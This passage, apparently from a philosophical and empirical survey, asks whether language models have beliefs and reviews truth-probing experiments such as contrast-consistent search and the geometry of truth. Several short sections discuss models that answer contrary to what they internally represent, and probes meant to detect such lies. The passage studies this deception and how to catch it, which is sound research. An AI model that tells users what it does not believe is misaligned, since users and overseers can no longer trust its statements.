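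But explaining incoherence by a shifted cut-off can make the view too easy to defend. If every framing gets its own cut-off, an interpretationist can explain away almost any consistent error, and little remains of the requirement that the believer be rational. Testing on an unseen framing prevents this, and the weaker models did much worse on that test, so the evidence that they have beliefs is weak. It is also incomplete, because Smolin and Wilder dropped every case in which a model failed to give 16 usable answers. For Llama 3.1 70B, that left only 63% of the Werewolf cases.

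*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) asks whether a model ought to be coherent. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, but a toaster is arational, since no standard of rationality applies to it. The paper argues that a base model need not be coherent, because its task is to model text from many sources that contradict one another. Further training for truthfulness gives a model a reason to be consistent, because the world contains no contradictions. On this account, contradictory answers would be a failure of rationality in a chat model trained to be truthful, but not in a base model. For an interpretationist, the contradictions are a problem in both models, since they make behaviour harder to predict.

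To test whether credences are coherent, researchers first have to measure them. Hofweber and colleagues treat belief as an internal state, but their measure uses only the model's output probabilities. They ask "Is it the case that $p$?" and compute

$$\text{cr}(p)=\frac{P(\text{assent})}{P(\text{assent})+P(\text{dissent})}$$

where assent covers "yes", "sure" and similar replies, and dissent covers "no" and its equivalents. If a model gives assent a probability of 0.6, dissent 0.2 and evasive replies the remaining 0.2, its credence is 0.75. Leaving out the evasions matters, because otherwise a model that often declined to answer would appear to doubt everything. Hofweber and colleagues also leave out replies such as "I am quite sure that $p$", so that researchers can check separately whether a model's expressions of certainty match its credence.

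### Moore's paradox

The philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out in 1942 that nobody can sensibly assert "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". The sentence could be true, since it often rains without people knowing. But by asserting that it is raining, the speaker presents themselves as believing it, and then denies believing it. A model that regularly made such assertions would be hard to interpret as a believer, because its claims about the world would suggest different beliefs from its claims about itself.

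Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether models understand the paradox when someone else produces it. They told 12 models, including members of the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families and Claude Haiku 5.5, about a speaker called Robin. Overall, the models judged Robin's paradoxical sentences more sensible than outright contradictions and less sensible than ordinary sentences, as people do. With reasoning mode on, the models' acceptance of the paradoxical sentences rose by an average of 53 percentage points when Robin was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, and so was not asserting it. The same change of context raised acceptance of ordinary sentences by only 6 points.

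The models did less well when the researchers asked for two sets of judgements that should agree. Each model was asked what Robin might say in each of 12 situations and, separately, which situations she might be in, given what she had said. One situation resembles a visitor having engineering evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but believing that it isn't. Most of the models predicted that such a speaker would say the skywalk is not safe, and ruled out "The skywalk is safe, but I do not believe it is". Yet when given a sentence of that form, they often answered that the speaker could be in that situation.

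With reasoning off, models made this kind of error in 2% to 34% of the situations where it was possible, depending on the model family. With reasoning on, the range was 27% to 58%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models were mostly recalling a rule about paradoxical sentences. The Qwen models and Haiku named Moore in more than 89% of their reasoning traces, though such traces may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

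For an interpretationist, this counts against crediting these models with a settled belief about when people assert things. If we suppose that a model thinks people assert only what they believe, we can predict what it expects Robin to say, but not how it interprets her. The experiment shows that a model can give good answers to one kind of question about a subject and conflicting answers to another, which a test using only the first kind would miss. It doesn't show a gap between the models' own assertions and beliefs, because every question was about Robin.

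### Good prediction without belief

Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. A short program could calculate a kidney-disease risk from a patient's age and medical history, then compare it with whatever threshold, costs or odds the question gives. Its decisions would be coherent, and $z$ would be its risk score. An interpretationist must either accept that the program has a very simple belief or require a wider range of behaviour for belief.

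Language models have a wider range than this program, since the same model handled tasks involving kidney disease, the game Werewolf and survey experiments. But every task was a single decision about one yes-or-no fact, and Smolin and Wilder leave longer tasks to future work. Goldstein and Levinstein set a stricter standard, and for them the crucial issue is whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained by the pursuit of goals. They found that models' play in games suggests this but doesn't settle it.

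The prompts also included an instruction to reason before answering. A model could write that a patient has about a 12% chance of disease, note that this is below 33.3%, and decline to screen. Its decision would then follow from a number in its own text. This need not be a problem for an interpretationist, since people also work things out on paper and act on the result. A representationalist would want to know whether anything inside the model functioned as a belief before the number appeared.

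The two views differ most over a model that lies. Hofweber and colleagues say that their measure captures only "revealed belief" and fails for models that have learned to answer contrary to what they believe. The same applies to $z$, which would match the lie if a model told it in all 16 answers. An interpretationist can reply that the lie should be detectable in the model's other behaviour, perhaps when it needs the true answer to complete another task. If no behaviour would ever reveal the lie, then on this view there is no hidden belief. A representationalist would disagree, and could point to an internal marker of the true answer that still shapes what the model says, for example by helping it keep the lie consistent.

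### Whose belief it is

If a language model has beliefs, the believer could be the weights that every conversation shares, a single run of the model with its own text, or a character that the model plays. Smolin and Wilder looked at the first two possibilities by letting a model reason about the same case several times.

They tested Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, with 30 cases in each setting. For every case, they sampled five passages of reasoning and asked for a probability five times after each one. One passage might make a Werewolf player look suspicious while another made the same player look innocent. Typically, about half of the variation in a model's estimates for a case depended on which passage came before the estimate.

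The researchers then asked all 16 questions after each of 20 passages per case. Answers that followed different passages predicted one another to some extent, but answers that followed the same passage generally did so better, sometimes by a large margin. So part of the pattern belongs to the weights and part to the individual run.

Interpretationism can attribute beliefs to a model as a whole or to a single run of it, depending on which yields the best predictions. That may be the whole model for a fact it reports in every conversation, but a single run for a suspicion about one player. Two runs can then disagree at the same moment without either being irrational, just as two people can. *Tools agents and sycophantic things*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, goes further and, for practical purposes only, treats each conversation as a separate subject, with no self that persists between them.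 The overlap that Smolin and Wilder found between runs is a reason not to ignore the shared weights.

Even a single run does not have one exact credence, because the other half of the variation came from answers that followed an identical passage. $z$ therefore summarises a spread of possible answers. The timing of a measurement also matters, since a probe that reads the model's activations at the end of a question may detect a leaning that the model later reverses in its written reasoning.

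## The view that a text predictor has no beliefs

People who deny that language models have beliefs usually argue that the models only predict text. This can mean that the network computes only predictions of text, that its training data contain only text, or that its training rewards only prediction. Each claim supports a different argument against belief.

### What a bare model computes

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) distinguishes the network, which he calls the bare-bones model, from the product built around it. In Shanahan's view, a user who types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is really asking which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of public text, and "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer. "The Shire" is an equally good continuation of "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to". The network does the same thing in both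 cases, even though the first answer is a fact about the world and the second is a fact about a novel.

Shanahan then imagines that Alice asks which country is south of Rwanda. Her friend Bob and BOT, a simple question-answering program built on a language model, both answer Burundi. Bob understands that Alice wants to know, and he could consult a map if she doubted him. The model inside BOT has at most learned that "Burundi" is likely to follow certain words. Shanahan calls it a category mistake to confuse this with knowing where Burundi is. A model can also learn that "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle", but it makes no sense to say that it therefore knows that twinkle twinkle little.

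His argument has three premises:

1. A bare language model only computes which tokens are likely to follow other tokens.
2. Nothing that only does this can distinguish truth from falsehood.
3. Only something that can distinguish truth from falsehood has beliefs in the full sense.

It follows that a bare language model has no beliefs.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, argue that a text predictor could still track truth. An investor who cares only about profits still has beliefs about companies, because those beliefs help her make money. Distinguishing truth from falsehood might similarly help a model predict the next token. The goal of a process doesn't determine how its products achieve that goal. In their later paper, Herrmann and Levinstein compare training with evolution, which favoured reproduction but still produced creatures that track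 the truth in some domains.

Two experiments that Goldstein and Levinstein describe support this reply. In the first, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a network on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The network first memorised its training examples, so it scored 100% on those but did poorly on new ones. After 10,000 passes through the data, it had learned a general method that amounts to adding the numbers on a circle, and it did well on new examples too. The training goal stayed the same throughout, so nobody could have inferred from it which mechanism the network was using.

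Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained a model called Othello-GPT on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Using probes on the model's activations, they could tell whether each square was black, white or blank, with an error rate of 1.7%. When they edited the activations to change a square, the model's predicted moves changed accordingly. A model trained only to predict sequences had therefore come to represent and use the state of the board, which its training data never described. Goldstein and Levinstein warn that the rules of Othello resemble a grammar, so a model of the board may fall well short of a model of the physical world.

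Neither experiment tested whether a network tracks truth, so the reply shows only that a text predictor could have beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann acknowledge this and regard the question as largely empirical, since accurate beliefs bring little advantage in some environments and forming beliefs at all isn't worthwhile in others. Text from the internet is a mixed case. Getting the physics right probably helps a network predict a physics textbook, but a conspiracy theorist's blog is easier to predict with an accurate model of what its author would write, even where that is false.

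Downes, Forber and Grzankowski (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, accept that language models are next-token predictors but object to the word "just". One could also describe a language model as a number cruncher. They think its training objective justifies going further and calling it a next-token predictor, and they argue that similar reasoning justifies going further still.

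Shanahan considered whether training might produce internal mechanisms that deserve to be called knowledge or belief. He replied that such mechanisms could not be sensitive to truth, because the network has no access to any external reality to check its words against. His argument therefore depends more on the network's lack of contact with the world than on the fact that it predicts text.

### Text without the world

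Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, had already argued that text alone cannot supply this contact. They distinguish form, which is the words themselves, from meaning, which links the words to something outside language. In one of their examples, a model is trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, then asked to run a program and give the output. They call this test ridiculous, because the code never shows what happens when a computer runs it. They think it is just as unfair to expect a model trained on English text to know what the words refer to.

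They also imagine a hyper-intelligent octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands. It has never seen the islands, but it learns the patterns in the islanders' messages well enough to impersonate one of them. Then an islander invents a coconut catapult and writes about it. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus cannot understand what the catapult is or how to build one, however many messages it has intercepted.

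Their argument runs as follows:

1. Meaning is a link between words and something outside language.
2. A model trained only on text receives the words but not what they are linked to.
3. Nobody can learn such a link from the words alone.

A model trained only on text therefore cannot learn meaning. To conclude from this that the model has no beliefs, a sceptic needs to add that a state can't be a belief about Burundi unless it is about Burundi.

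Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models are causally connected to the world, though indirectly. Cats cause people to write about cats, and this writing shapes a model's activations. Representation doesn't always require a direct connection. A barometer can represent a coming storm, but the storm doesn't cause the reading, since a fall in air pressure causes both. They add that scientists form hypotheses about things too small to see, and that a sufficiently capable octopus might likewise work out what sort of world would produce the messages it reads. They admit that there is little direct evidence of language models doing this.

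There is better evidence that text conveys how things are related. Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave GPT-3, a text-only OpenAI model, grids of zeros containing a single 1 and asked where the 1 was. After seeing examples that covered only north and east, GPT-3 could also answer for south and west. Likewise, after seeing examples that matched names for shades of red to numerical colour codes, it could match names for shades of blue to their codes. The researchers also tested it on rotated versions of the colour space, so that it could not succeed just by remembering codes from its training data.

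GPT-3 had apparently learned from text how colours are arranged relative to one another, and a few examples were enough to determine the rest. But the colour codes are also text, so a sceptic can say that nothing in the experiment connected the word "red" to anything red. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that structure may not be enough, since different sets of physical properties could share the same structure. They add that even if the grounding argument succeeds, it doesn't apply to models that also take images as input.

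### Checking claims against the world

Shanahan thinks that to have beliefs, a system must both receive input from the world and be able to update its beliefs appropriately in the light of evidence. He points out that a model that answers questions about pictures might say "dog" because it detects a kennel. He thinks talk of belief would be less problematic if the system made guesses about an image, had somebody check them, and then retrained itself to avoid the false ones.

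Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, says he never meant to claim that systems built on language models cannot have beliefs. He is concerned with when it is appropriate to use the word. Its original use is in situations like someone checking whether a pot is full of water, then changing what they say and do. A bare model is furthest from this kind of situation, and a simple chatbot is a little closer. Systems that can see, retrieve web pages or run code are closer still, and systems that control a robot or a character in a virtual world come closest. The closer a system is, the less caution is needed in talking about its beliefs.

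The philosopher Grace Helton's work suggests a stricter version of the requirement. She argues that we ought to change a belief in response to strong evidence against it, and that we must therefore be able to, since nobody is obliged to do the impossible. A deployed model's weights are usually fixed, so it might seem unable to change its mind. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model can still learn from its prompt. They cite Xie and colleagues (2021), who found that GPT-2 learned from examples in its prompt in a way that resembled Bayesian updating. This suggests looking for beliefs in the activations, which change as the model reads, rather than in the weights.

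The premise that models only predict text is also less accurate than it was in 2022, because many chatbots can now search the web and run code, and the model reads the results before continuing. If a search contradicts something the model wrote earlier, the model can correct itself, which is roughly what Bob does when he consults a map. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) still calls next-token prediction the core idea of models like ChatGPT, and this is a fair description of how they produce an answer.

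Developers now also train models by reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check. For example, they run the code that a model writes and reward the model if the code passes a set of tests. The reward depends on what the code does, not on how closely it resembles code that people have written. Bender and Koller had already conceded that a model might learn something of what Java means from unit tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs, if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. Developers who run the tests during training directly supply the connection between the code and what it does.

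These changes weaken the sceptical case unevenly. Passing tests may teach a model what code does, but not where Burundi is. Search results are mostly more text, so they will not persuade someone who accepts the octopus argument. Shanahan would attribute any resulting beliefs to the whole system, including its search tool, whereas a probe reads only the network.

### Truth as the standard of correctness

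Hofweber and colleagues grant that a model's internal states may represent the world and ask whether any of them are beliefs. People represent many things they don't believe. There is nothing wrong with imagining you are the head chef of a French restaurant when you aren't. But if you believe it, your belief is defective simply because it is false, even if it makes you more confident in the kitchen. Philosophers express this by saying that belief aims at truth.

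Hofweber and colleagues use this idea to argue against belief in base models:

1. A belief is defective whenever it is false.
2. Whether an internal state is defective depends on what it is supposed to do.
3. A base model's internal states are only supposed to help it predict its training text.

A false state in a base model is therefore not defective if it helps with prediction, so it is not a belief. Suppose most of the training text repeats the myth that Napoleon was unusually short. A state that represented him as short would be false, but it would help the model predict that text, perhaps better than a state that represented his height correctly.

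Hofweber and colleagues argue that base models do not generally have beliefs but that other models might. If human raters reward truthful answers, further training can select internal states because they help the model answer truthfully, and truth then becomes part of what those states are for. A camera could have a similar effect by making a model's states respond to what is in front of the camera. Training on text that developers selected because it was true could also have this effect, though text that merely happened to be true would not be enough. They are unsure how well these methods can tie a model's states to the truth, since raters reward what they believe to be true and a camera shows only how things appear. They note that philosophers have raised similar doubts about human perception.

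Shanahan disagrees about further training. He imagines a divisive politician called Boris Frump. A base model might complete "Boris Frump is a" with either praise or an insult, while a model trained on raters' preferences might write "well-known politician". In Shanahan's view, the second model still predicts likely words, but words that raters would also approve of. He argues that the finished model matters more than how it was trained, whereas Hofweber and colleagues hold that the training determines what the model's internal states are for.

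The weakest point in the argument against base models is the claim that their states have no purpose beyond prediction. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss theories on which a toad's perceptual state represents small, dark, moving things because detecting them helped its ancestors catch flies. The state's function is to detect such things, even though evolution favoured it because it aided survival. Training could likewise give a model's state the function of tracking truth because tracking truth helped the model predict text. Someone who rejects this has to explain why human beliefs have that function when evolution selected for reproduction. They might appeal to the way people correct one another and give reasons, but that argument would no longer be based on the training goal.

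### Which disputes experiments could settle

Researchers can test whether predicting text leads a network to track truth. Levinstein and Herrmann suggest putting more pressure on the model to do so, for example by asking it to think hard about "Rome is the name of a country" instead of only showing it the sentence. If this works, probes might find a clearer signal. They also want to identify the hidden variables that models use to predict text. But they acknowledge that some of the work is conceptual, because a sceptic could accept that a variable behaves like truth and still deny that it is the kind of thing that can be true or false.

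Bender and Koller's argument is harder to test. They discuss models that learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, without any translated examples. They write that if these models became as accurate as those trained on translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but they suggest it might instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Anyone could discount almost any performance this way, so experiments on what models represent internally are more likely to lead to progress.

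If Hofweber and colleagues are right that the reason for choosing the training text matters, no experiment on a finished model could show whether its states aim at truth. Suppose two developers start from the same weights and train on the same text in the same order. One chose the text because it was true, and the other didn't care whether it was. The two models would have identical weights, but one might have beliefs while the other had none.

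Goldstein and Levinstein consider unstable answers potentially the most serious threat to the claim that models have beliefs. If a model's answers change when a user slightly rewords a question, it is hard to see the model as having a settled view or goal. Experiments can address this threat. Goldstein and Levinstein consider treating each conversation as a separate believer, an idea from the previous section. Answers should then at least be stable within a conversation. Alternatively, the model may have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say things it doesn't believe. In that case, a good probe of the model's internal states should classify a statement the same way even when the model's answers about it differ.

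## The experiments that found a truth signal

A probe can give a steady reading only if the activations contain something it can detect. Three studies from 2022 and 2023 gave early evidence of a truth signal, meaning something in the activations that lets a probe separate true statements from false ones, whether or not it represents truth.

### A probe that needs no labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues wanted to find out what a model has learned about questions that people can't reliably answer. Human labels wouldn't help with such questions, and the model's own answers may repeat errors from its training text. So they looked for a direction in activation space that satisfies the logical rule that the answer to a clear question can't be both yes and no.

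Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), starts with a question such as "Are cats mammals?". The researchers write it out once with "Yes" attached ($x^+$) and once with "No" ($x^-$), and record the activation at the last token of each version. The two activations differ partly because the texts end in different words. To remove this difference, the researchers subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No". A linear probe then gives each version a probability of being true, and training adjusts the probe to minimise the sum of two losses:

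$$L_{\text{consistency}}=\big[p(x^+)-(1-p(x^-))\big]^2, \qquad L_{\text{confidence}}=\min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2$$

| $p(x^+)$ | $p(x^-)$ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 | 0.2² = 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | (0.5 − 0.5)² = 0 | 0.5² = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | (0 − 1)² = 1 | 0² = 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | (0.2 − 0.1)² = 0.01 | 0.2² = 0.04 | 0.05 |

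A probe that assigned every answer a probability of 0.5 would be perfectly consistent but useless, so the confidence loss penalises it. The consistency loss is still needed because a probe that assigned both answers a probability of 0 would minimise the confidence loss.

The first and last rows have the same total, although their answers are opposite. CCS therefore sorts questions into two groups without indicating which group is "yes". Burns and colleagues scored each test set both ways and kept the higher accuracy, so even a useless probe would average slightly above 50%. They suggest that conjunctions could in principle identify the groups. If two statements fall into different groups, one of them is false, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement, and the group it falls into should be the false one.

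"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that uses no labels, on six models and ten datasets. Few of the questions were about plain facts. Many asked whether a review was positive, what topic an article covered or which ending suited a story. The averages exclude one model, T0, because it had been trained on nine of the ten datasets. Across the other five, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for favouring one answer over the other. A logistic probe trained with labels reached 83.7%, which shows how much information CCS had missed.

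The results were weakest for GPT-J, which has six billion parameters. It was the only one of the six models that just continues text from left to right, as the models most people now use do. CCS scored 61.7% on it, compared with 56.0% for the model's own answers and 78.1% for the labelled probe.

Transfer between tasks was better evidence of a general signal. Probes trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets, slightly more than probes trained on each dataset separately. A probe that had only learned which label was more common in the Amazon data would not have been this accurate on the other datasets.

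Burns and colleagues also tried to make the models answer wrongly by starting the prompt with absurd answers, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The activations apparently still contained information that the answers no longer showed. But the other models mostly resisted the false answers, and a prefix of correct answers had a similar effect, so the prefix may have confused UnifiedQA instead of leading it to imitate falsehoods. CCS also held up only when it used activations from UnifiedQA's encoder, which processes the question. With activations from the decoder, which writes the answer, CCS accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, about as much as the accuracy of the answers.

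CCS showed that a direction correlated with right answers can be prominent enough to find without labels. That direction may not represent truth, because the two versions of a question can also differ in other properties. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that the property CCS finds need not be knowledge.

### A classifier tested on unfamiliar topics

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a classifier with labels and tested it on a topic left out of its training data. They expected a model to represent whether a sentence is true because this affects what comes next. For example, the text after "The sun orbits the Earth" may well be about this being an old misconception, while the text after "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to be about the other planets.

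Azaria and Mitchell assembled 6,084 sentences about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For the first five topics, they took true sentences from tables and made false ones by substituting a value from another row, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". ChatGPT wrote the scientific facts and their opposites, which two people checked. The classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, so it could detect patterns that no single direction would capture. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, repeating this for each topic.

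Average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7B, an early Meta model, and 83% for LLaMA-2-7B. Both figures are for the best of five layers, which Azaria and Mitchell identified from the test results. At the other layers, the averages were 64% to 69% for OPT and 71% to 81% for LLaMA. Accuracy also varied widely by topic. At LLaMA's best layer, the classifier got 92% of the city sentences right but only 69% of those about chemical elements, perhaps because the training text contained less about elements.

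Several comparisons suggest that the classifier was using something OPT had computed about the sentences. The same type of classifier was only 54% accurate when it used the internal states of BERT, an older language model. Asking OPT directly whether sentences were true, after giving it a few labelled examples, was also about 54% accurate. When the researchers shuffled the labels, the classifier fit only 62.5% of its training data, compared with 86.4% for the real labels, so it wasn't just memorising sentences.

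The classifier's scores also differed from the probabilities OPT gave the sentences. OPT gave "The Earth is flat" a probability about 18,000 times as high as "The world is round and rotates", probably because the first is short and common. The classifier scored the flat-earth sentence at 0.03 and the other at 0.62. It also made mistakes, such as scoring the true sentence "Kevin Durant is a basketeer", which uses a rare word for a basketball player, at only 0.05.

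On 245 sentences that OPT had written, the classifier's best accuracy was 64%. It rose to 71% after the researchers used some labelled sentences to choose a better threshold. GPT-4 reached 84% on the same sentences without access to OPT's activations. Although the paper's title refers to lying, OPT's false sentences were ordinary errors, and nothing suggested that it was trying to deceive anyone.

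*Truth is Universal* (2024) points out that the sentences in the training data were all affirmative. The classifier did much worse when Levinstein and Herrmann added negations. Researchers still use the classifier. *LUMOS* (2026) adapts it to multiple-choice questions by attaching each option to the question and choosing the option with the highest score.

### Cities, Spanish words and numbers

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, designed their data to distinguish truth from things that usually accompany it. They wrote simple sentences on three subjects:

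- locations of cities, such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine"
- translations, such as "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'", which is false
- comparisons of numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", also false

For the false city sentences, they chose each country as often as it appeared in the true ones, so a sentence ending in "China" was no more likely to be true than any other. They also wrote opposites of their sentences, using "not" or "smaller than", and joined pairs of city sentences with "and" or "or". For a harder test, they borrowed messier sentences from other researchers, including Azaria and Mitchell's sentences about companies. They ran all the sentences through three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

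They used patching to decide which activations to study. They gave the model two labelled examples, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada", which it had to label "TRUE" or "FALSE". They then ran the model again with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the sentence true. Finally, they copied activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one at a time, and measured how far each copy moved the model's answer from "FALSE" towards "TRUE".

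In the 13-billion-parameter model, three groups of activations made a difference. One was at the city's name and probably encoded which city it was. Another was at the end of the prompt, where the model was about to answer. The third was at the sentence's last word and full stop, where most truth probes take their input and which come before the part of the prompt that calls for a verdict. The pattern was less regular in the largest model, where the full stop mattered for city sentences but not for translations.

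### What the plots show

Marks and Tegmark next recorded activations at the full stop without the labelled examples or the request for a verdict, so nothing in the text prompted the model to judge the sentence. They plotted these activations using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, without using labels. In the two larger models, true and false sentences still formed visibly separate clusters along the top two directions.

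The clusters in the plots separated partly because the sentences within each dataset have the same wording and subject, so truth is one of the few things that varies. The clusters often separated along the same direction for different subjects, but not always, which makes the plots weaker evidence of a general signal.

For sentences comparing numbers, the results changed with model size. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the activations clustered by surface features, such as whether the sentence contained the word "eighty". In the 13-billion-parameter model, both types of comparison separated into true and false, but the direction that marked true "larger than" sentences marked false "smaller than" ones. In the largest model, a single direction separated true from false for both types.

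Marks and Tegmark suggest that larger models develop more abstract features. A smaller model might represent something like how closely two words are associated. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated in both "Beijing is in China" and "Beijing is not in China", but only the first sentence is true, so only a more general feature would match the truth in both. However, they tested only three sizes from one model family, which is limited evidence for a trend.

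### Transfer and the control for likely text

The researchers then trained probes on one subject and tested them on the others. They compared logistic regression, CCS and the difference-of-means direction, which they call mass-mean probing. In the two larger models, all three probes scored above 95% on Spanish translations after training only on number comparisons, as long as the training set included both "larger than" and "smaller than". The two subjects share almost no vocabulary, so the probes can't have relied on particular words.

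Training probes on both statements and their opposites generally improved their transfer to new data. A feature such as word association correlates with truth in one half of the training data and with falsehood in the other, so it does little to help a probe separate true statements from false ones.

The most obvious alternative explanation was that the probes were detecting likely text. A model trained to predict words must represent how likely they are, and true sentences are often more likely than false ones. The correlation between truth and the log probability that the largest model gave a sentence was 0.95 for the Spanish translations and 0.85 for the city sentences. With "not" added, these correlations became −0.89 and −0.63, because the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in" is still France, which makes the sentence false.

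To test whether truth probes only detect how likely a text is, Marks and Tegmark collected 10,000 passages that made no factual claim. Each ended in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely, according to an earlier 13-billion-parameter LLaMA. If likelihood were all the truth probes detected, a probe trained on these passages should have performed as well as the truth probes. It worked on the Spanish translations, but it did worse than chance on some datasets where the true sentences were the unlikely ones. The truth probes must therefore have used something besides likelihood.

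Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they still can't separate what is true from what people commonly believe, since all their sentences were uncontroversial.

### Steering with the truth direction

A model may not use the signal that a probe finds. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (Walker, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) points out that a later layer can erase even a perfect separation. Marks and Tegmark therefore tested their directions by steering the model. They gave it two labelled Spanish translations and a third to judge. At the last word and full stop of the third, they added the truth direction to the model's activations if the translation was false and subtracted it if it was true. They scaled each direction so that, according to the probe, adding it would turn the average false statement into the average true one. Kenneth Li and colleagues had already used a related technique, inference-time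 intervention, to make a model answer more truthfully. Marks and Tegmark's test was harder in one respect, because their directions came from statements about other subjects, such as cities.

They measured the effect by the model's probability for "TRUE" minus its probability for "FALSE", averaged over statements. If this is $D^+$ for true statements, $D^-$ for false ones and $D^-_*$ for false ones after steering, then

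$$\text{effect}=\frac{D^-_*-D^-}{D^+-D^-}$$

Suppose the average is 0.6 for true statements and −0.4 for false ones, a gap of 1.0, and steering raises the average for false statements to 0.37. That is a rise of 0.77, so the effect is 0.77 ÷ 1.0 = 0.77. An effect of 0 means that steering did nothing, and 1 means that the model called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. For true statements, the calculation is reversed. The table gives the results for mass-mean directions.

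| Statements that supplied the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

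A direction learned from sentences about cities could thus reverse much of the model's judgement about Spanish words. But in the 13-billion-parameter model, the logistic direction from the same city sentences had effects of only 0.13 and 0.19, even though both kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well. A researcher who had tested only the logistic probe might have concluded that the signal hardly affected the output.

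More accurate probes didn't always steer the model better. Adding "smaller than" sentences to the probe's training data improved its accuracy on the translations but cut the steering effect in the 13-billion-parameter model from 0.71 to 0.26. Marks and Tegmark don't have an explanation for this.

The bottom row is the main reason for caution. The direction found using likely and unlikely text, which had nothing to do with factual claims, made the models treat false statements as true about as well as some of the truth directions did. It was much weaker at making the largest model treat true statements as false. Marks and Tegmark suggest that it worked because truth and likelihood are closely correlated in the Spanish translations. Steering on negated translations, where the correlation is reversed, would better separate the two.

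The model also only had to choose between "TRUE" and "FALSE". The experiment shows that the direction influences explicit verdicts, but not that the model uses the same direction when it gives advice or answers an ordinary question.

### Why a text predictor might encode truth

None of the three studies explained how such a signal could arise from predicting text. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most writers to add that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can therefore predict the second one better.

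They looked for this pattern in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled 71,274 events as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1% were false. If false events were scattered at random, two events from the same article would both be false 0.044% of the time. The actual rate was 0.09%, about twice as high. This is weak support for the hypothesis because the labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened. A truthful report that talks did not resume would count as containing a false event.

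To test whether the pattern was enough to produce a truth signal, the researchers created an artificial language. Every text has four tokens: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute, as in "France's capital, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". With probability $\rho$, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both are random. A model that has memorised the facts can use the first pair to identify which kind of text it has been given.

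Knowing this improves its prediction of the last token. Suppose that half the texts are true and there are 512 possible attributes. Without considering the first pair, the best the model can do is to give "British" a probability of about 0.5 every time. If it checks the first pair, it can give "British" nearly 1 after "Paris" and 1/512 after a wrong capital. When there are very many attributes, the average saving per text, in bits, approaches

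$$H(\rho)=-\rho\log_2\rho-(1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

This is 1 bit when half the texts are true and 0.08 bits when 99% are. So the incentive to track truth is largest when true and false texts are equally common, and it disappears if all are true.

Ravfogel and colleagues trained a very small transformer, with one attention layer, on texts that were 99% true. Within about 1,000 batches it had memorised the facts, and it predicted the correct second attribute even when the first was wrong. Nothing else seemed to change until about 7,500 batches, when a linear probe could suddenly separate true texts from false ones. At about the same time, the model became less confident after a wrong first attribute. The signal appeared later when 99.9% of the texts were true, and did not appear when all of them were.

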